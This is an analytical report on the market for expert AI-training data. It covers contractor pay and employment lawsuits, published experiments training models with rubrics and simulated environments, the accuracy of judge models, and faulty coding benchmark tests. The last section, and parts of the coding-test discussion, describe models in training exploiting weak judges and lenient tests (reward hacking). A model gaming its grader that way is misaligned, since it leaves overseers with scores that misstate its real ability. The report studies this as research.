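The best evidence that expert work pays well comes from another vendor, micro1. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses micro1's records of more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. In all four fields, they earned more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. Those with the rarest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35% to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned hardly any more.

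But an hourly premium raises a worker's total pay only if she gets enough hours. A lawyer who normally earns $100 an hour for a 40-hour week makes $4,000. With a 40% premium she would need almost 29 paid hours a week to match that, and micro1's hourly comparison doesn't show whether she would get them. The number of hours hardly matters to someone who keeps her main job and trains models in the evenings, but it mattered more than the rate to the people Dzieza met who had lost other work.

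Surveys of these workers are scarce, and the organisations that conducted or paid for them have a stake in the results. The Communications Workers of America, a union, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. It found that 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Someone who works 20 hours at $30 an hour and waits unpaid for another eight earns about $21 an hour overall.

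The union's sample is small and covers data workers in general, so it may include few of the doctors and lawyers who write rubrics. Scale AI commissioned a study from Oxford Economics (2025) that presents annotation as a source of new economic opportunities. The payroll company Deel gives a better idea of how many people do this work. In *Teaching AI to think*, Cunningham (2026) counts more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organisations by the end of 2025. Their pay ranges from $15 an hour for annotators in the Philippines to $100 for specialists.

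### Lawsuits over employment status

Vendors treat most of these people as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime, paid breaks or unemployment benefits. In several California lawsuits, workers argue that they are employees. Workers filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months to March 2026, following similar ones against Surge AI and Scale AI. The plaintiffs in all of them cite the companies' "extraordinary control" over the work, which contractors can do only on the company's platform after the company has trained them.

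The suit against Surge accuses it of requiring unpaid training, ending projects without warning, and failing to pay for overtime or breaks. Surge called the suit "without merit", and the case had gone to arbitration by December 2025, according to *The army of fact-checkers marking AI’s homework* (Fortson, 2025). Scale was settling by March 2026. In one of the Mercor suits, a worker alleges that he accepted a project without knowing it would require him to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he then risked losing access to the platform if he refused. Hagberg's general answer for Mercor is that this is project-based contract work, which is also the company's position on the central legal question.

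Project Nova paid $16 an hour, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire from those states, but that people there who were already on the project could continue at that rate. Paying them that rate is unlawful if they are employees but may be legal if they are contractors.

If courts decide that AI trainers are employees, human data of every kind will become more expensive, and rubric prices would rise more than those of products that need fewer hours of expert work. Vendors might also move the work abroad. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing several vendors, says that Uber needs drivers in a particular city, while a data vendor can recruit wherever people will accept lower pay. Some companies may be starting to employ trainers whatever the courts decide. HireArt's *2026 AI Trainer Compensation Report*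 (2026) describes a growing preference for employing them on fixed contracts, a service that staffing firms like HireArt sell.

### Foody's hundred experts

In *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, Foody (2025) argues that demand for contractors renews itself even as they teach models to do their work. He describes a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes in an AI agent's use of a software tool and wrote rubrics for them. At first all of them could easily make the agent fail, but six months later only 20 could.

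Mercor then gave the agent more tools and asked for tasks that would take a person more than ten hours. All 100 people could again make it fail. Foody concludes that labs will need experts as long as people can do tasks in the economy that agents can't.

The first half of the story shows how quickly one kind of task loses its value. If the decline was steady, the number of people who could still defeat the agent halved about every two and a half months. A vendor that sold only such tasks would soon have had little to sell. The second half gives labs a reason to move to environments, since an agent can't work with several tools for the equivalent of ten hours unless someone has built software for it to work in. Longer tasks also take more paid hours to write and check, so spending on experts could rise even if labs ordered fewer tasks.

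Foody runs a company that profits if he is right, and he doesn't identify the model or the profession, or say how many attempts each person had. The recovery also has more than one explanation. An agent may fail a ten-hour tax task because it doesn't know enough about tax, in which case the lab needs accountants. It may also fail because it loses track of what it did in the third hour. A lab could perhaps fix that with long programming tasks, where graders are cheaper, and the accountants' advantage would then disappear faster than it did the first time.

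Daniel Kang said in *Feeding the machine* that if labs are right about where AI is heading, the need for human data should fall as models improve. The reporters found the opposite in late 2025, with labs spending more than ever on increasingly specialised data. That spending supports Foody's view for now, as do Mercor's growing sales in 2026 and the nearly 4,000 open roles on AITraining.jobs in December.

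Contractors can run out of work even while total demand grows. Dzieza interviewed a man with a master's degree in linguistics who had written rubrics steadily for a year. Late in 2025 it became increasingly hard for him to make the models fail, because they found the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. He went from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. The same thing happened to everyone else on the project, and the project ended. Five months later he still had no work, and the adverts he saw were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

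His project reached the same point as Foody's, which had only 20 people left, but nobody added tools or longer tasks. The lab may have decided that linguistics wasn't worth a more expensive round. Foody's reasoning allows for this. He compares filing taxes, which people pay for every year, with teaching a model to file them, which somebody has to do only once. If that is right, vendors can keep growing only by moving on to new work, and they have no particular reason to keep the same workers.

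The anecdote is therefore better evidence about the market than about careers in it. Even as evidence about the market, it is limited because it covers only one round of improvement and labs can change their plans quickly. xAI, for example, stopped hiring specialists nine months after promising to increase their number tenfold.

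## Experiments that train models on rubrics and in environments

Several companies and universities have published experiments in which they train a model on rubrics or in an environment and measure the improvement. Most of these experiments use small open models. The labs that pay doctors and physicists to write rubrics and tasks keep their own tests private, and their spending doesn't prove that models learn more from this material.

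### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, published in July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, one on about 20,000 medical questions and the other on about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both working from reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. Because models wrote them, this part of the study doesn't test rubrics written by experts.

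One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction is calculated as 780 units, but the recommended starting dose is about 150. GPT-4o's rubric gives five points for the right formula, five for recommending about 150 units, four for explaining why a partial correction is safer, and fewer for less important criteria.

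The method works less well when the reference answer contains little information. For a question about boric acid, the reference is a single sentence, that the acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so most of o3-mini's seven criteria had to come from elsewhere. One awards four points for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a word that also appears in the question and is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

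During training, the model answered each question 16 times, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. A single rating from 1 to 10, based on the whole rubric, worked better overall than a weighted sum of separate verdicts. The simplest baseline used the same kind of rating without a rubric.

Compared with that baseline, rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26% would count as a 30% gain.

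The science result is smaller but more convincing, because multiple-choice questions have correct answers. HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, much as the training did, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both, so some of the 31% may come from the model learning what that judge accepts.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. It performed worse than the question-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required. A lab therefore needs a new rubric for each question, rather than one medical rubric for all of them, so vendors can sell more rubrics unless a model can write them.

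### Physicians' rubrics and machine-written ones

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing what vendors sell. Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested it on another 1,000.

| What the judge model had when it rated answers | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
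| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics improved on the plain rating by 10.9 points, but showing the judge a reference answer alone gained 7.8 points. The paper describes even the weakest rubrics as significantly better than the reference answer alone, although the difference is only 0.3 points. Training the model to imitate experts' answers, without any scoring, produced only 20.4%.

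The machine-written rubrics' lead over the physicians' is too small to show that they are better. The paper elsewhere reports 37.2% rather than 35.9% for what looks like the same set-up, so results may vary by more than a percentage point between runs. GPT-4o's rubrics also reached 34.2% without any reference answer, almost matching the physicians'. These results go against the interests of Scale, which sells human expertise, so they are more credible than results that favoured its products.

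Three months later, another Scale AI team found a clearer benefit from human rubrics. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used human-written rubrics for 1,500 everyday requests and 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The science rubrics averaged 18 criteria. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same small model that already follows instructions. The model did better on seven of nine measures when trained with the human rubrics than with rubrics written by o3-mini. On new science problems, for example, its rubric score rose from 33.6% to 39.2% with human rubrics and to 37.1% with o3-mini's.

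The two papers disagree less than they seem to. In the work by Rezaei and colleagues, o3-mini apparently wrote its rubrics without reference answers, and in the HealthBench experiment physicians also did better than a model that wrote rubrics without them. The physicians lost this advantage only when the model had a good answer to work from. Expert knowledge seems to help, but an expert may be able to supply much of it by writing one good answer for a model to turn into a rubric.

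### Finding criteria by comparing answers

The main purpose of *Online Rubrics Elicitation* was to add criteria to rubrics during training. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion, worth nine points, is mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about acidic conditions still gets all nine points, so training on this rubric doesn't discourage the remark.

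Their method looks for such differences each time the model trains on a request:

1. The current model writes eight answers. A comparison model writes eight more. This is either the model as it was before training began or as it was just before the latest update.
2. o3-mini reads the answers in pairs, one from each model, along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights.
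3. A further step removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.
4. A judge model scores the current model's answers on the human criteria and the new ones together, and GRPO uses the scores to update the model.

In the carbon dioxide example, step 2 might produce a criterion for leaving out unrelated chemistry. The process runs again at the next update, so the new criteria can cover habits the model has just picked up.

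The table shows results for the version that compares the model with its own previous state. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge model to compare the tested model's answers with another model's, and GSM8K consists of school math problems.

| Test | Before training | Human rubrics | Human rubrics plus new criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 30.0% | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
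| Arena-Hard | 50.0% | 52.4% | 56.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.7% | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| GSM8K | 79.2% | 79.9% | 80.5% |

The largest gain over human rubrics alone was 8.6 percentage points, on AlpacaEval. The score was only 48.1% when o3-mini derived its criteria from single answers instead of pairs, so most of the gain came from comparing answers rather than from having more criteria.

These results are much less impressive after correcting for length. Human rubrics raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 16 points, but the length-corrected score didn't rise. The model had apparently learned to write longer answers, a fault that Gunjal and colleagues find in reward models. The new criteria added 2.4 points to the corrected score and about 2 points on GPQA-Diamond, so their real benefit is probably closer to 2 points than to 8.6.

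If methods like this spread, training will still use comparisons, but vendors may earn nothing from them. In this experiment, o3-mini made all the comparisons, while humans wrote the rubrics, which Scale could sell.

Some researchers still pay people to compare reports. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 16 annotators who read two research reports at a time and chose the better one, taking 10 to 15 minutes per pair. The annotators wrote no rubrics, but they explained each choice in a sentence or more. The researchers used these explanations only to check quality and trained on the choices.

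### A lab that bought its rubrics

Both Scale AI papers describe training models with seven billion parameters, far smaller than the models labs sell. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. Meta bought 1,645 conversations from Surge AI, each with a rubric for judging the model's final reply. Surge's annotators looked for requests that a model failed to follow and wrote up to 20 criteria for each, and other people then reviewed the criteria.

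These conversations form a benchmark. For training, Meta wanted far more rubrics than it considered practical for people to write, so it trained a model to write them, using a small set of expert-written examples. It also trained a judge model on people's marks. Reinforcement learning with these two models raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the benchmark by 6.7 percentage points.

The gain is measured against the model before training, so it doesn't show whether the same effort spent on preference labels would have done as well. In this experiment, a lab used purchased rubrics as a starting point for generating others. A lab that does this may order fewer rubrics than it trains on, which makes it harder to infer purchases from the size of a training run.

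*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment that trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct directly on some of the rubrics Meta had bought, using about 320 requests for training and 81 others for testing. The average rubric score on the test requests rose from 0.756 to 0.795. That estimate is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 81 requests to choose which stage of training to report. The score on the training requests had begun to fall by the fourth pass through the data, so a lab can't make up for a small set of rubrics just by training on it longer.

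### Rubrics against reward models

Neither Scale AI paper compares rubrics with reward models trained on preference labels, the product that rubrics are supposed to replace. The baselines in both papers are ratings by judge models. Researchers elsewhere have compared rubrics with such reward models, but they have never used expert rubrics.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, compared checklists with reward models for choosing the better of two answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of many user requests and was then trained on the choices made with either a checklist or a reward model. The training used direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote and applied the checklists, with programs to check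 requirements such as a word count. Other researchers had already trained the two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on preferences.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, per instruction) | 79.9 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
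| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

The paper's title overstates its results. Checklists did best on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether an answer follows explicit instructions about things like format and content. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, which use more ordinary requests. It still led on AlpacaEval by 41.5 to 37.1 after the correction for length, so length doesn't fully explain its advantage. Checklists and preference labels each did better on the tests they resemble.

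The larger model's ratings alone don't explain the checklists' success. When the larger model rated answers without a checklist, the model trained with those ratings scored 76.1 on InFoBench, worse than before training. The comparison with Skywork and ArmoRM is uneven, though, because they had learned from preferences about other requests and other models' answers, while a lab would normally collect labels on its own model's output.

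Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), at the chip company NVIDIA, matched the data more closely in *RLBFF*. They used about 40,000 requests, each with two answers and short written reviews by annotators. A language model turned the reviews into yes-or-no verdicts on principles such as clarity or accuracy, and the researchers kept those on which the annotators agreed. They trained one reward model on these verdicts and another, a Bradley–Terry model, on preference labels for the same requests and answers.

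They then used each reward model to train Qwen3-32B. Its score on the second version of Arena-Hard rose from 44.0 to 47.5 with the preference-trained reward model and to 55.6 with the one trained on principles. On WildBench, another set of real user requests, the preference-trained reward model made almost no difference, while the other raised the score from 67.6 to 70.3.

These are the strongest results here in favour of written criteria over preference labels, but some of the 8.1-point difference on Arena-Hard may come from the extra computation used by the reward model trained on principles. It reasoned before giving a verdict and took more than ten seconds per answer, while the preference-trained model took less than a tenth of a second.

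Wang and colleagues also built a fast reward model from the same principles, without the reasoning. They tested whether it could identify the better of two answers, and it scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, against 78.5% and 68.9% for the preference-trained model. But they had chosen a principle to suit each category of question. When they used accuracy of information for every category, the model's lead shrank from 5.1 points to 3.4 on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench. Some of the principles are also odd. For JudgeBench's reasoning problems they used "ethical compliance", which they may have picked because it scored well.

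In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) found that higher accuracy at predicting preferences didn't necessarily lead to better models after training. Viswanathan and colleagues found much the same. The Skywork reward model was far more accurate than their checklists on a standard test of reward models, but the model trained with the checklists scored higher on three of the five benchmarks.

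The NVIDIA experiment doesn't compare costs either. Writing a review of several sentences takes longer than recording a preference, so the annotators' principles probably cost more than the labels did. A principle such as clarity is also much more general than the criteria a lawyer would write for one contract.

### What a fixed budget buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine-made preference labels at equal spending, but they did not compare labels with rubrics. They priced a human label at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. A machine-made label, for which one model wrote a pair of answers and another judged them, cost about one cent for general requests and two cents for summaries. A budget of $1,000 therefore bought 769 human labels or, for general requests, about 98,000 machine-made ones.

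Researchers trained three small models and measured how often a judge model preferred the models' answers to reference answers. Machine-made data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then stopped helping. At $1,000 or less, human labels helped little and never beat machine-made data that cost the same. With 10,000 human labels, which cost $13,000, two of the three models became more helpful than the best version trained on machine-made data. In summarization, models trained on human labels never matched those trained on machine-made data.

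The result depends heavily on the price of a human label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of its own human-annotated pairs at $0.10 to $0.70 each. At ten cents, 10,000 labels would cost $1,000, and at that budget human data would have been the better choice on helpfulness for two of the three models. Expert labels would cost more. A lawyer paid $141 an hour who takes 1.9 minutes per choice costs about $4.50 a label.

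The human and machine-made data differed in their requests and answers as well as their labels. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, so they may have gained more from better answers than from better labels. Mixing the two kinds of data generally did worse than using the better one alone.

Still, the experiment suggests that demand for human preference labels could fall even if rubrics are no better. A lab that wants preference pairs for everyday conversation can have a model make them for a cent each, much as DeepSeek did for R1. Companies may be shifting their spending from generalists' labels to experts' rubrics partly because they can now replace the labels so cheaply.

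### Training in a simulated company

There is less published evidence on training in environments than on training with rubrics. The most relevant study, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), comes from Surge AI, and the company's chief executive, Edwin Chen, is a co-author. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained a model in Surge's simulation of a computer parts seller. The simulation contains more than 2,500 records, such as orders, products and warranty policies, and 23 software tools for searching or changing them.

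They trained Z.ai's large model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks and tested it on another 150. The model attempted each training task 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the company's systems. A judge model then compared the final response with an expert's rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met. In testing, an attempt passed only if it met every criterion.

After one pass through the training tasks, the model's pass rate on the test tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, equivalent to about 17 more tasks out of 150. Mehta and colleagues also tested the model on software it hadn't trained with.

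| Test | Content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | customer service at a different shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel | several software functions called at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple | single software functions | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The gain on τ²-Bench Retail is the least surprising, because that test also involves looking up orders and applying a shop's policies. Toolathlon is better evidence that the training carries over, because its 108 tasks include managing computer servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The model also became more reliable, completing 19 of the tasks in all three runs, compared with ten before training. It took more steps per task, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough checking.

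They suggest that the benefit was broadest on tasks structured like those in the simulation, such as retrieving data in several steps and producing organised output. They give Toolathlon scores by category only for the trained model, so a reader can't check this. The trained model scored 37.8% on data analysis and finance and 8.3% on tasks in the note-taking program Notion, but it may already have been better at data analysis and finance before the training.

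The evidence for transfer between professions is much weaker than for transfer between programs. Toolathlon's finance tasks test whether a model can work with financial data in software, not whether practice in customer support makes it better at evaluating a loan or a contract. Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical model on medicine and their science model on science, so their results don't show whether skills transfer between professions. A vendor that sells environments for ten professions needs to know whether training on three of them would be nearly as good as training on all ten.

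Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert-written rubrics. But they trained in only one environment, so they can't tell whether these features produced the gains or whether practising with any software tools would have done so. A crude simulation with 1,000 machine-written tasks might have raised the Toolathlon score just as much. They acknowledge this limitation and propose comparing the environment with versions that have synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or fewer records.

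GLM 4.6 was also an awkward starting model. If Surge had already sold environments to Z.ai, as Kourabi and Patel believe, the experiment measures what one more Surge environment added to a model that had already trained in others. A model without that training might have gained more, or it might have gained less if the earlier training had prepared GLM 4.6 to learn from this environment.

### The missing comparison

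Scale AI and Surge AI wrote three of these studies and sell the kinds of product they tested. Their commercial interest may have influenced what they compared, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and Gunjal and colleagues even published results that make expert rubrics look replaceable. None of the three includes a model trained on preference labels, so a buyer can't use them to choose between preference labels and the newer products.

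To make that choice, someone would have to spend the same amount on expert preference labels, expert rubrics and environment tasks, then use each to train a copy of the same model. The table roughly estimates what the money would buy in law, assuming that lawyers earn $141 an hour, that the vendor pays them two-thirds of its revenue, as Mercor does, and that an environment task costs $1,000.

| Product | Price of each | Number for about $210,000 |
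|---|---|---|
| Preference label, 1.9 minutes | about $6.70 | about 31,000 |
| Rubric, 10 hours | about $2,115 | 100 |
| Environment task | $1,000 | about 210 |

A hundred rubrics is less than a third of what the small *Autorubric* experiment used for training. If a lawyer could write a good rubric in one hour, the same budget would buy 1,000 rubrics. The result could therefore depend as much on how long a rubric takes to write as on how well a model learns from it, and it would also depend on computing costs.

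The test would need as much care as the training, because rubric-trained models tend to do well when rubrics decide the score, and the Skywork reward model did best when a judge compared whole answers. A fairer test would have lawyers grade the models' work on new legal tasks without knowing which model produced it, and perhaps have accountants do the same in their field to check whether the training transfers.

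A large lab could probably do much of this with data it owns, by extending the tests that some buyers already run on vendors' data. If it found that one product was clearly better value, it would have little reason to tell its competitors.

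## Tests of whether rubrics and graders are accurate

A model in training learns to do whatever its grader rewards, even when the grader is wrong. Researchers have looked for grading mistakes by comparing judge models' grades with experts' grades and by reviewing the tests that grade code.

### HealthBench and its judge

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a public example of the kind of rubric labs commission. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations and nearly 50,000 criteria, about ten per conversation. The rubric for the collapsed neighbour, which gives credit for telling the user to check for a pulse, comes from HealthBench.

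For HealthBench, OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge model and had physicians grade some of the same answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts. Usually two physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Researchers often measure a judge model's accuracy with macro-F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that this metric scores the judge separately on the criteria an answer met and those it didn't, then weights the two scores equally. A judge therefore can't score well just by being lenient. Physicians marked 77% of the HealthBench cases as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

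GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with both figures ranging from 55% to 75%. (This range must come from a stricter measure than simple agreement, since physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases.)

Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. A vendor could reduce disagreement only slightly by having its experts fill in missing details, because these gaps explained about 3% of the variation.

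A judge model can agree with physicians as closely as they agree with one another and still be unsafe to train on. Different physicians make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over thousands of answers. If a judge model makes the same mistake every time, the model in training can learn to exploit it. The comparison also covers only the 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations, so it gives little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations.

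### Specific criteria and cheaper judges

Experts can agree much better when the criteria are specific. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting that each call for a report of several pages. One finance criterion requires the report to state that breaching a vaccine fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. When two more experts marked 1,127 of the same items, agreement was 0.912 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the experts were equally strict, that is equivalent to a macro-F1 of about 0.96.

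The judge models did much worse than that. GPT-4.1 reached 0.763 and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.792. On HealthBench, disagreement among physicians limited how well any judge could do, but here the limit was clearly the judge models themselves.

To reach their agreement, the experts each spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, including marking three models' answers, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. A vendor that skips this review could deliver rubrics that look similar but are much less reliable.

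A cheap model can be a good judge. The open model GPT-OSS-120B almost matched Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost $0.70 to run on half the benchmark, compared with $41.46 for Gemini. But GPT-4.1-nano, another cheap model, scored answers from OpenAI's o3 14.5 percentage points too low and answers from xAI's Grok 4 less than one point too low, which would badly distort a comparison of the two models.

Xie and colleagues tested even smaller judges in August 2026. They compared the verdicts a model wrote with those from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal activity. The table shows their results for science answers and the results from the two professional benchmarks.

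| Judge | Answers judged | Compared with | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | HealthBench | physicians | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1 | ProfBench | experts | 0.763 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ProfBench | experts | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, written verdict | science questions | GPT-4o | 0.443 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdict | science questions | GPT-4o | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | science questions | GPT-4o | 0.835 |
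| Qwen3-8B, probe | science questions | GPT-4o | 0.864 |

Xie and colleagues trained the probes to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts and then measured how well they did so. The probes' high scores therefore don't mean they were better judges than Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers judged a different set of answers as a check, they agreed with GPT-4o on about 91% of criteria by weight.

The most accurate judge didn't train the best model. Training with the 1.7B probe raised a model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, but a model trained with the slightly more accurate 8B probe reached only 0.506. The larger probe scored many answers close to the maximum, so GRPO had fewer differences to learn from. Xie and colleagues tried only one training set-up, but their result suggests that a lab can't choose a judge by its agreement scores alone.

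### Tests that fail correct code

Grading programs avoid the vagueness of a judge model's verdict, but they can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of a problem and tries to fix the code. Hidden tests, usually taken from the human programmer's original change, then grade the fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. OpenAI had picked tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, but some of the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may also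 be faulty.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one human programmer had added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests required that name. The task description never mentioned it, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. In one such task, the programmer had fixed three problems, but the description covered only one of them.

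Coding environments share this weakness when vendors build them the same way, from an old bug and the tests that came with its fix. The original programmer wrote those tests to confirm one solution, so they may reject others that work. OpenAI had already paid engineers to screen SWE-bench for this fault, with three reviewing each task, before it released the Verified version.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two judge models to search the whole benchmark for overly specific tests, and both flagged 23% of the tasks. Aggarwal and Hu rechecked failed solutions to flagged tasks after one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, had loosened the tests, and 61% passed, though some of these may still have been wrong. When they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed solutions passed.

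Tests that check for details missing from the task description can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the required parameter from the software's release notes. Training on such tasks could teach a model to recall or guess what the original programmer did, which is of little use on a company's private code.

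### Wrong work that passes

Tests can also make the opposite error and pass bad work. Datacurve, which makes the coding benchmark DeepSWE, estimated both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve used a judge model to review attempts at 30 tasks and estimated that the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The table applies those rates to 1,000 attempts, of which 400 are correct.

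| | Tests pass it | Tests fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work (400 attempts) | 304 | 96 |
| Wrong work (600 attempts) | 51 | 549 |

Training would discourage 96 correct attempts and reinforce 51 wrong ones. With the same error rates on a hard task with only 20 correct attempts in 1,000, about 85% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. Buyers' minimum pass rates would screen out many tasks whose tests are too strict, but not those whose tests accept bad work.

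Developers can easily mistake a faulty test for a weak model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 faults in the verifiers of one coding suite, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Human reviewers found 249 faulty tasks out of 731, and an automated review with a final human check found 200. The problem human reviewers reported most often was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. They found it in 9.4% of tasks, more than twice the share that the automated review found.

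Datacurve reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for its own benchmark, DeepSWE. But *Veritas* (2026) describes a harder check, in which one piece of the reference solution was removed at a time and the tests were run again. In 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, a solution with a piece missing still got full marks. Some of the missing pieces may not have mattered much. Still, Datacurve measured only how often the tests accepted wrong solutions that models wrote. A model in training writes far more wrong solutions and receives a reward whenever one passes.

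Even sound tests leave out much of what programmers value. The evaluation group METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that projects had already adopted. Some of the rejected AI changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests don't check.

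METR found only one problem out of 27 in which the tests had rejected a valid change, which seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. But METR's sample is small, and maintainers judged whether they would accept a change, not just whether it worked. OpenAI also audited only tasks where faulty tests were especially likely.

### Reward hacking under rubrics

Buyers rank resistance to reward hacking as their most important requirement, and an experiment at Scale AI shows how quickly reward hacking can become a problem with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three more capable models checked the verdicts but did not influence the training.

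At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. The table shows how many of these criteria all three checking models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

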